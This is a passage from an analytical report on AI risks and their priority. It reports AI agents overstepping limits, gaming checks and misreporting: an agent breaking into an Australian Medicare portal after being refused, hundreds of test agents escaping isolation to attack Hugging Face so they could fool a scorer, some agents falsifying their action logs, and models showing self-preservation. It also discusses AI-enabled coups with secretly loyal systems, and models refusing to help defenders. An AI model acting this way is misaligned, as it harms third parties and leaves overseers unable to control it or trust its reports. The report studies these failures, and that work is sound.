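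On the accumulative path, privacy violations and malicious use are among the harms that could lead to the largest danger, so they are not separate from it. Stopping fraud or limiting surveillance might therefore make a collapse less likely. Gradual harms are also easier to observe, since researchers can track job losses, cyberattacks and trust in institutions for years before a collapse. But they don't know how much damage a society can take before it fails.

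The two paths can also combine. Weak institutions would make it easier for either a misaligned system or a small group of people commanding a powerful, obedient system to take control of a society.

### Evidence before the event

Evidence about the decisive path is of a different kind from evidence about privacy violations and malicious use. The FBI can count fraud complaints, and privacy researchers can measure how often a system identifies the right person. These figures are flawed, but they provide a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Superintelligence has no comparable past cases. The absence of a takeover so far is weak evidence about the risk, because nobody has built a system that could attempt one with a good chance of success. Experts who estimate the probability of a takeover therefore have to rely on judgment.

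Testing can't fully make up for the lack of a base rate. If an agent behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, the usual statistical conclusion is that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. An agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day could still fail up to 30 times a day. This limit holds only if real use resembles the tests, and tests can't reproduce the most important situation, in which the system is able to take control. Good behaviour before that point might reflect good aims or merely a lack of opportunity, so the first clear evidence of bad aims could be the takeover itself.

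Ethics also limits testing. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results would clearly apply to real use. They argue that for the most dangerous properties such a study may never exist, because a fully realistic test would create the danger it was meant to measure. Researchers wouldn't, for example, release a model onto the internet to find out whether it could survive there.

This makes the argument hard to refute as well as confirm, and supporters should not treat every reassuring result as a sign that a system is hiding something. The argument would be weaker if misaligned behaviour became steadily rarer as models became more capable, including in tests that the models could not recognise as tests. It would be stronger if resistance to correction grew with ability and appeared without any prompting.

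Migliarini and colleagues compared models' self-preservation rates with their scores on a difficult science test and found no consistent relationship. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3%, while its successor GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the test, had a rate of 61.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only slightly lower than GPT-5.1 and showed almost no self-preservation. How a company trains its models seems to affect self-preservation more than how capable they are, at least at present levels of ability.

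## Incidents that belong to more than one category

Real incidents often don't fit neatly into the three concerns. In three well-documented cases from 2026, users of the social network X used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Grok images were both malicious use and a privacy violation. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into anything, and none of the systems was superintelligent.

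### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and is available on X, which he also owns. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have it alter a photo of a real person with a short text prompt. Many used it to undress women, and some did the same to children. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, these users worked from ordinary photos people had posted online, and the victims included celebrities and politicians.

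There is no reliable total for the sexualised images Grok produced. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said Grok at one point produced more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour, including images of adults. At that rate, Grok would have made 23,000 images in less than four hours, so the total for all victims was probably far higher. But the hourly figure describes a busy period, and multiplying it by the length of the episode would exaggerate the total. Neither figure shows how many people the images depicted.

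The users' intent makes this malicious use. Some may have thought of it as a joke, but they could hardly have believed that the women had agreed. People could already fake such pictures with editing software, but that took time and some skill, and Grok made it so easy that far more people tried.

The privacy harm of a fake image is less obvious, because the image reveals nothing true about the person. The MIT repository's definition would arguably exclude it, but contextual integrity explains the harm better. A woman who posts a holiday photo expects friends and strangers to look at it, but turning it into pornography breaks the norms of that setting. Regulators took a similar view. Dufresne found that the company had used people's personal information without consent and had broken Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. Britain's data protection regulator described the harm as losing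 control of personal data, according to The Independent's *Data regulator investigating X over sexual images created by Grok chatbot*.

Grok's failure was a basic one. Its users only had to type what they wanted, whereas the attackers in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign had to deceive Claude about who they were. BetaKit reports that xAI launched the image tool without proper safeguards and added more only during the Canadian investigation. xAI shares responsibility for the images even if it didn't intend them, because it decided what the tool would refuse.

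Dufresne recommended that xAI suspend the tool until it could show that its safeguards worked. The company refused but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits. The European Union's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December 2026, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of the ones it has. The Canadian case suggests that enforcement matters more, since Dufresne found a violation under existing law but has no power to make the company suspend the tool.

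### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs how an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released in November 2026. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI had the agent research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. After the Medicare website also refused it access to some information, it broke into the site.

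It saw aggregate health statistics, the names of internal files and parts of the website's programs and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records or other personal information, and a briefing for the responsible minister came to the same conclusion.

On this evidence, the incident was a security breach of a health website but not a privacy violation, because the information wasn't about any identifiable person. Australia has had far worse breaches that didn't involve a rogue agent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several, including a 2024 cyberattack on the prescription service MediSecure that exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people.

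ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal held no individual records. This protected patients whatever the agent did, so the absence of a privacy violation is no evidence that the agent would have left medical records alone.

No person intended the break-in, and the research task was harmless. The agent was misaligned in that it pursued its task past limits its developers expected it to respect. Several safeguards then failed in turn. OpenAI did not stop the agent, the old website had a weakness, and the government did not notice the break-in. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not reported it.

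OpenAI was slow to tell the government. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but did not email the government until 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, 92 days after the breach. 83 of those days had passed before OpenAI told anyone in government.

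OpenAI said it had wanted to establish the facts first. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in October that waiting had been a mistake and that companies should report such incidents even with partial information. Kwon was right, because the weakness stayed open to other attackers while OpenAI investigated. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 other organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents, so routinely waiting for complete facts could leave many of them exposed.

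The inquiry's early advice was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A separate government review led to larger changes. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law, and that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including compulsory reporting within a fixed time. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI system.

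The inquiry's final report makes 46 recommendations, none of which is law yet. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, explains one that deals directly with the delay. Regulators would be barred from using the information in certain compulsory incident reports to punish the company that made them, but they could still investigate independently. This would give companies less reason to wait for their lawyers.

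### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had reduced their tendency to refuse such work, because refusals would have hidden what they could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 took part in an attack that reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

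METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Each task required a secret piece of data as proof of a successful hack. The agents found a way to produce this proof without doing the hack, but in their reasoning they assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained it and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face to look for information about how the scorer worked.

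Early press reports described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. METR thinks the more important motive was to learn how to fool the scorer, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined partly because it would help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been active in the exchange for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. About 7% of the agents in the dataset falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only in small trials. In the cases the researchers read, these agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

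The investigation had serious limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read the records. They could not run the unreleased model that was mainly involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed questions also did not cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. The report is therefore much better evidence of what these agents did than of how others will behave.

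People disagree about whether the attack was a failure of alignment or of security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better isolation won't be enough as models improve, and that companies need to change how they train them, though nobody yet knows how. He quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who considers the incident convincing evidence that misalignment will be a key concern. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls it a major warning shot in her personal newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

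Security specialists focus more on the conditions that allowed the attack. In the Geo News article *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), Katie Moussouris of Luta Security says that companies and government testers lack ways to contain and monitor such agents and warn the people affected. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, says his own agents had achieved similar results without the latest models. Vlad Korsunsky of the security company Tenable, quoted in the Indian Express article *OpenAI’s AI agent went ‘rogue’ and hacked another company*, thinks that any highly capable model with a goal and reduced restrictions will look for weaknesses it can use.

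Both explanations are partly right, because fixing either problem would have prevented the attack. Agents that respected the limits of their task would not have used a gap in their isolation, and properly isolated agents could not have reached Hugging Face. But poor security only explains how the agents got out, not why over 90% of a large group joined an attack that they described as unethical in their own reasoning.

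That percentage should be read with caution because the agents were reading one another's messages, which makes them closer to one group than to 533 separate tests. Their situation was also unusual, with impossible hacking tasks and fewer refusals than normal. The Medicare breach three weeks earlier is a useful comparison because it involved an agent that also lacked the usual safeguards but had an ordinary research task and had not been asked to hack anything. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

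There is therefore good evidence of misalignment, but much weaker evidence that agents will seek power over people. The agents were trying to pass a test. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, although OpenAI later reported that they went on to compromise more of its own systems. This was a serious failure of control, but not the permanent loss of control that superintelligence theorists warn of.

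The attack looked like malicious use to Hugging Face, which had reported it to the authorities before anyone knew where it came from. But no person had chosen the target. The published findings don't establish a privacy violation, and the agents were far from superintelligent. The incident fits none of the three concerns as people usually describe them, though it clearly belongs to AI safety.

### Surveillance by states

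In the Grok case, the loss of privacy was itself the harm. A government that wants to silence its critics can use privacy violations to cause other harms, because the police can't arrest an anonymous writer until they know who she is.

Surveillance used to require many people to read letters and listen to calls, which limited how many citizens a government could watch closely. AI removes much of that limit, since a search for an anonymous writer's name can now cost only a few dollars. Some of the names will be wrong, but this might not trouble a government that rules by fear, because if the police question an innocent man about a post he didn't write, his neighbours still learn to be careful about what they write.

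Human Rights Watch examined a police app from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The system behind the app collected personal data from many sources and singled people out for lawful behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Their study covers one country and an older kind of AI, but it is rare evidence that surveillance technology can achieve its political purpose.

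Government surveillance is hard to assign to one category. The MIT repository lists malicious surveillance under misuse, but a government will usually claim that it is preventing crime, and its own laws may allow what it does. Safeguards against misuse offer limited protection, because if a company refuses to help, a state can train its own model or download one. Privacy law may not help either, because it often exempts security agencies. Limiting data collection is more dependable, since a future government can't search records that don't exist. This matters even in democracies, where a later government may misuse data that an agency collected for a good reason.

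### Seizing power with AI

A small group might also use very capable AI to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this risk should be taken seriously. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do their jobs, this protection would disappear.

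Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If AI replaced all but 20 of them, the chance that nobody exposes the plot would be about 82%. Real plotters choose people they trust, and soldiers often follow orders without knowing the whole plan, so large plots sometimes succeed. But a plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be stopped by one of them.

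Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A head of state or a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to the person in charge. Someone who helps build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, so that they seem to serve everyone until a coup. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

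Malicious use and superintelligence overlap when people plot to cause harm with an AI that is secretly loyal to them. The harm is intentional, which makes it malicious use, but the plan works only because the AI is extremely capable. Making AI more obedient would only help the plotters. But a secret loyalty would look much like misalignment to anyone testing the system, because in both cases the system would be hiding its real aims. Tests that can find hidden aims are therefore useful whether a person planted those aims or training produced them by accident.

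The argument is still speculative. Armies would have to trust AI with important decisions before a plotter could exploit that trust, and they may be slow to do so. Exclusive access may also be brief, since open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones in cyber capabilities. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could be enough to matter. The danger from loyal systems doesn't depend on such a lead, because a government could openly put them in charge of the police and the army, one department at a time.

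### Choosing a response

The categories are useful for deciding whom to hold responsible. Police can prosecute a man who makes fake sexual images of a colleague, and this may deter others. Threatening the agent that entered the Medicare website would be pointless, so the law has to give OpenAI a reason to control its agents, as the proposed Australian offence would. The privacy category draws attention to the victim. A woman whose photo Grok altered needs the image removed whether or not anyone identifies the user, and privacy law gives her a claim against the company too.

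Sorting incidents causes trouble when an organisation picks one category and ignores what lies outside it. Australian officials treated the Medicare breach as a cybersecurity incident and rated its impact as low, which was right for the data the AI agent had seen. But an AI system that breaks in after a refusal is also a safety problem, and Information Age reports that the agency had not contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked about it, nine days after OpenAI's email. Officials also wrote in a briefing that the breach had no regulatory implications, but the government announced a new regulator because of it less than two months later.

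Laws can have the same problem. Under the Online Safety Act, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, could investigate X for spreading the Grok images. According to The Independent's *UK investigation launched into X over Grok AI’s sexual images*, Ofcom could not investigate xAI over illegal images from the separate Grok service, because of how the law covers chatbots. The law treated the two services differently because they were different kinds of product, even though a victim would suffer the same violation from either.

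Safeguards designed for one category can hinder the response to another. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, leading American models refused to help because the material looked like hacking. The refusals were meant to stop malicious users, but the models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI had relaxed the same kind of restriction for the agents in its test, so the attacking agents faced fewer restrictions than the people trying to stop them.

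## How urgent each risk is

No government or company can work on every AI risk at once, so each has to decide what to do first. That decision depends on how much harm a delay would cause, as well as on the size of the risk. A homeowner with a leaking roof and an old boiler may call the roofer first, even though a new boiler would cost far more than the roof repair, because every rainy night ruins more of the ceiling and the boiler will probably last until spring.

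### Importance and urgency

Four things matter in such a choice:

- *likelihood*: how probable the harm is within a given period
- *severity*: how bad it would be
- *reversibility*: how far people could undo it afterwards
- *lead time*: how long prevention takes to work once people start on it

The *importance* of work on a risk is the total harm that the work would prevent on average. Its *urgency* is how much less harm the work would prevent if it started later. If B(t) is the expected harm prevented by work that starts at time t, the importance of starting now is B(0), and the urgency for a delay of length d is B(0) − B(d).

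Deflecting an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 200 years would be as important as anything people could do. But if the job took 20 years, starting a year later would do no harm. A stolen bank card is trivial by comparison, yet an hour's delay in cancelling it can cost the owner most of her savings.

A risk is less urgent if its harm can be undone, because people can wait to see how bad the harm is and then repair it. Urgency also depends on how long it takes to address the risk. If a danger is ten years away and addressing it takes eight years, the work has to start within two.

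Privacy violations and malicious use are already causing harm, and every month of delay allows more of it. The lead times for addressing them are often known and fairly short. Australian officials took the weak Medicare website offline five days after OpenAI's email arrived, and the European ban on AI tools that digitally undress people in images took effect about a year after users began making such images with Grok. Nobody knows the lead time for making a superintelligent system safe, because nobody knows which research would achieve it.

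Waiting can also have benefits. Later researchers will know more about the systems they must control, and work on the wrong design may be wasted. If LeCun is right that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, some of today's research on controlling them won't help much with whatever replaces them. This is a fair reason to postpone some of the work, but a much weaker one when the first serious failure could be permanent, because people would then learn what they needed to know too late to use it.

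### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI risks so far. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

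The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

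The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the risks closest to malicious use and superintelligence, and for two conditions that could make both worse.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
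| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks are malicious use by definition, while dangerous capabilities can do harm with or without a malicious person. Of the 24 risks, misalignment is the closest to superintelligence. The figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks are too close to rank, since their 95% intervals are about 17% to 26% and 15% to 28% respectively.

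Loss of privacy is not among the five risks that experts rated most severe on average in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. With pragmatic mitigations, its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, since no risk fell below 5% and privacy was not one of the five that stayed above 10%. The experts were more worried about particular sectors, agreeing that publishing, telecommunications and data processing were extremely vulnerable to loss of privacy and rating health care as highly vulnerable.

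The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, this time from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them, compared with the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked at random. The experts therefore did not agree on which risk was most concerning. Neither privacy nor misalignment was among the top five.

Saeri and colleagues at MIT argue that most established rules for managing risk, citing those from dam safety, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and require action. If the percentages are anywhere near correct, this is a strong argument for doing more. But it doesn't help anyone decide which risks to address first, because 18 of the 24 risks reach 10% under business as usual.

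Those 18 figures also don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had a 10% chance and all were independent, that chance would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the same event would set off most of them, it could be little more than the 21.5% for the largest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance and warn against inferring it, because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

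### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe in this study does not have to kill anyone. The experts had definitions of the five levels for ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, reproduces them in full. These are the definitions for three of the ten:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
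| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach of up to 1,000 people's identifiable data |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach of up to 1 million people's identifiable data |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to the collapse of privacy in a society |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

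If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it at the highest level any of those harms reached. A risk that might cost $100 billion could therefore count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standard a million deaths would be about a hundred times as bad as that loss.

The privacy definitions set a low threshold for severe harm and a very high one for catastrophic harm. The cyberattack on Australia's MediSecure, which did not involve AI, exposed the data of 12.9 million people, enough to count as "severe". To count as catastrophic, an event would have to be closer to a change of government than to a larger leak. Much of the expected harm to privacy would therefore come from events that are not catastrophic, so ranking risks by their chance of catastrophe will make privacy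 look less important than it is.

On the financial scale, AI-related fraud is already severe, because Americans reported losing more than $893 million to it in 2025. If the Consumer Federation of America's much higher estimate of $6.3 billion is correct and losses stay at that rate, they will total about $32 billion over five years, which falls in a gap between the scale's levels, from $10 billion to $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues created this gap when they raised the threshold for catastrophe, after people who tested the survey pointed out that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

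The study's average severity should be read with similar care. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the severity levels from 1 to 5, multiplies each number by that level's probability and adds the results. A risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic has an average severity of 2.55.

Averaging the levels treats every step between them as equally large, although the step from severe to catastrophic can add millions of deaths. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 1,000 people, and another has an even chance of doing nothing or killing 10 million. The first would score 4 and the second 3, but the second would kill 5 million people on average. The five highest averages in the study lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little.

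### How reliable the percentages are

The respondents may be more worried than most experts, because someone who thinks AI risks are exaggerated has less reason to spend hours rating 24 of them. Anyone with enough experience could nominate themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track took part.

The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 84 said they knew about weapons and cyberattacks, 106 about privacy and 125 about misalignment. People often choose a field because they think its problems are serious, so the people who rated each risk were likely to take it seriously. Two risks may also have different ratings partly because different groups of people rated them.

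The published figures are averages, which can hide sharp disagreement. If 80 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 20 put it at 85%, the average is 21%, although nobody gave that answer. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. On misalignment, some expected AI systems to make sustained attacks on critical infrastructure, while others doubted that AI could have goals of its own.

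The format of the question may have raised the figures too. People who aren't sure tend to spread their points over all the options. An expert with no idea who put 20 points on each of the five levels would give a 20% chance of catastrophe, close to the highest results in the study, so a result near 20% is weaker evidence of alarm than it seems. The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because an even spread has an average severity of 3 and the leading risks scored well above that.

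The ratings also predate the 2026 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. One expert expected frontier models to complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks on their own by 2030. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, the slower of its two rates, models will complete 80-hour tasks with a 50% success rate in the second half of 2027.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at about 3%. The median *superforecaster* (a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put it at about 0.4%. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01% to 0.35% from such tournaments for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

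Much of that gap comes from the different definitions of a catastrophe. The threshold was about 800 million deaths in the tournament, but a million deaths or a $100 billion loss in the Delphi study. The tournament also reported medians, which a few very high estimates can't raise much. The definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, even when both answer the same question.

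It is hard to know which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Specialists know the technology better, but their knowledge may make a vivid disaster seem more probable than it is. Saeri and colleagues say that their results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. That is a loose test, because an estimate of 21% would meet it against any forecast above about 2%.

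Even accurate percentages would measure the size of each risk, not its urgency. The difference between the two scenarios, 9 points for weapons and cyberattacks and 8 for misalignment, is a rough estimate of how much mitigation could reduce each risk by 2030. If the danger were spread evenly over the five years and mitigations worked immediately, a year's delay would lose a fifth of that reduction, or 1.8 and 1.6 points respectively. But the danger from misalignment will probably grow as systems become more capable, and the measures against it may take years to develop. The experts were not asked how long any measure would take or whether it would work, and their ratings leave out everything after 2030.

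### A worked example

Lead time can change the ranking, as an invented example shows. A foundation has ten years and can fund work on either privacy or superintelligence. The privacy work takes a year to set up and then prevents 3 units of harm a year for nine years, or 27 in all. The superintelligence research would reduce the chance of a 10,000-unit loss by a tenth. If that chance is 1%, the research prevents 10 units of harm on average (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1), and if it is 5%, the research prevents 50. But the research takes six years and prevents nothing if a superintelligent system arrives before then.

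| Work | Saved if it starts now | Saved if it starts a year later | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 27 | 24 | 3 |
| Superintelligence, 1% chance of loss, arrival in year 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Superintelligence, 5% chance of loss, arrival in year 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Superintelligence, 5% chance of loss, arrival in year 7 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Superintelligence, 5% chance of loss, arrival in year 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
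| Superintelligence, 5% chance of loss, arrival equally likely in each year | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Superintelligence, 1% chance of loss, arrival equally likely in each year | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If there is enough time to finish the research, which work is more important depends on the chance of loss, and the two are equally important at 2.7%. Urgency depends much more on when the system arrives. If it arrives in year 10, the foundation can wait three years without losing anything, but if it arrives in year 7, a delay of one year makes the research worthless.

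Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so the last two rows are the most realistic. With a 5% chance of loss, privacy work is more important (27 units saved against 20), but superintelligence research is more urgent (a year's delay loses 5 units against 3). A foundation that can fund only one should choose privacy. If it can fund both but must start one a year late, it should start with superintelligence, because that order saves 44 units in total instead of 42. With a 1% chance of loss, privacy work is both more important and more urgent.

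The choice of forecast can therefore reverse the ranking. If the foundation had enough time, the research would save 170 units using the Delphi panel's 17% for misalignment, but 3.5 units using the highest tournament figure, 0.35%. This comparison exaggerates the disagreement between the forecasts, because the tournament's catastrophe was far larger and a fair calculation would also use a larger loss. Even so, more careful privacy figures would not settle the ranking, because the misalignment forecast is so uncertain.

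The assumption that the research reduces the chance of loss by a tenth matters just as much but gets less attention. If the true reduction is a hundredth, a 5% chance of loss gives a saving of 5 units instead of 50. Forecasts of catastrophe don't help estimate this reduction, since a danger can be very likely even if nobody knows how to reduce it.

If the loss were a million units, the research would match the privacy work at a 0.027% chance of loss. In this kind of calculation, a large enough catastrophe can outweigh any present harm, even if its probability is little more than a guess. This is a good reason to be suspicious when the whole case for a project depends on a tiny probability, and to ask for evidence that the work would change that probability. A 5% chance is not remote, however, since people buy insurance against much less likely events.

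Malicious use is urgent in the same ways as both privacy violations and superintelligence. Fraud causes losses every year, so delay steadily adds to the harm, as it does with privacy. An engineered virus might cause one enormous loss or none, and defences such as better vaccines take years to prepare. The steady losses are a reason to work on fraud now, and work on vaccines should not be put off because a year passes without an attack.

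### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

Some critics think that talk of superintelligence is itself harmful because it draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who work on the social effects of AI, argued this in a 2023 statement responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. In their view, the harms come from the decisions of companies building AI today, such as taking people's data without permission and exploiting workers, and regulators should focus on these practices.

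*Nature* made a similar argument in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It added that the idea of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies because it makes their products look impressive and lets their executives dominate the discussion about regulation. Companies might well prefer debating future machines to having their training data investigated.

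The critics are right that attention is limited, since a parliament that spends a session on superintelligence has less time for data protection. But a company's motive for talking about a danger is not evidence about whether the danger exists. Such talk also doesn't necessarily protect companies from regulation. Australia's government announced a new AI regulator after a rogue OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare website, although the plans are not yet law.

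In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people worry less about AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were already much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

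Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. The experiments were large, and the plans were registered in advance, so the researchers could not pick a favourable analysis after seeing the results. But participants read only a few headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage, and they were members of the public, not the officials and editors who decide what gets attention.

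The experiments also measured worry. People can be very worried about both leaks and superintelligence, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other, so it is still untested whether talk of superintelligence shifts funding or delays laws. Researchers could test this by showing legislators' staff the same headlines and then asking them to divide a fixed budget or choose which of several bills should come first.

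The evidence so far is mixed on whether warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from other risks. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped its privacy section in 2026 but kept its chapter on loss of control, which is the kind of displacement the critics describe. A government that reads only this report will learn less about privacy than it would have a year earlier. But in the same year, the European Union's ban on undressing tools took effect and Canada's privacy commissioner ruled against the company behind Grok, even though warnings about superintelligence were more prominent than ever.

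How much money superintelligence research diverts from privacy research depends on what its donors would otherwise have funded. Suppose donors give £10 million to superintelligence research, but would otherwise have given £1 million to privacy research and £9 million to malaria prevention. Privacy research has then lost only £1 million. Critics who count all the money spent on superintelligence as a loss to work on present AI harms assume that its donors would otherwise have funded that work. Interviews with large donors, or their grant records from before they became interested in superintelligence, could show how often this is true.

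## Safeguards the three risks share, and where they conflict

Some safeguards reduce all three risks, so work on one risk doesn't always take money from the others. A developer can apply these safeguards before training, after training, when storing the finished model, when connecting it to tools, and while people use it. The most serious conflict arises during use, because a company that wants to catch criminals has to examine what its other customers write.

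### Filtering the training data

A model can't reproduce a telephone number that was never in its training data, and it will struggle to explain a laboratory method that the data didn't describe. Developers can therefore remove some dangers by deleting text before training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main dataset. Many were harmless, so a less strict version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to put the safe ones back. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

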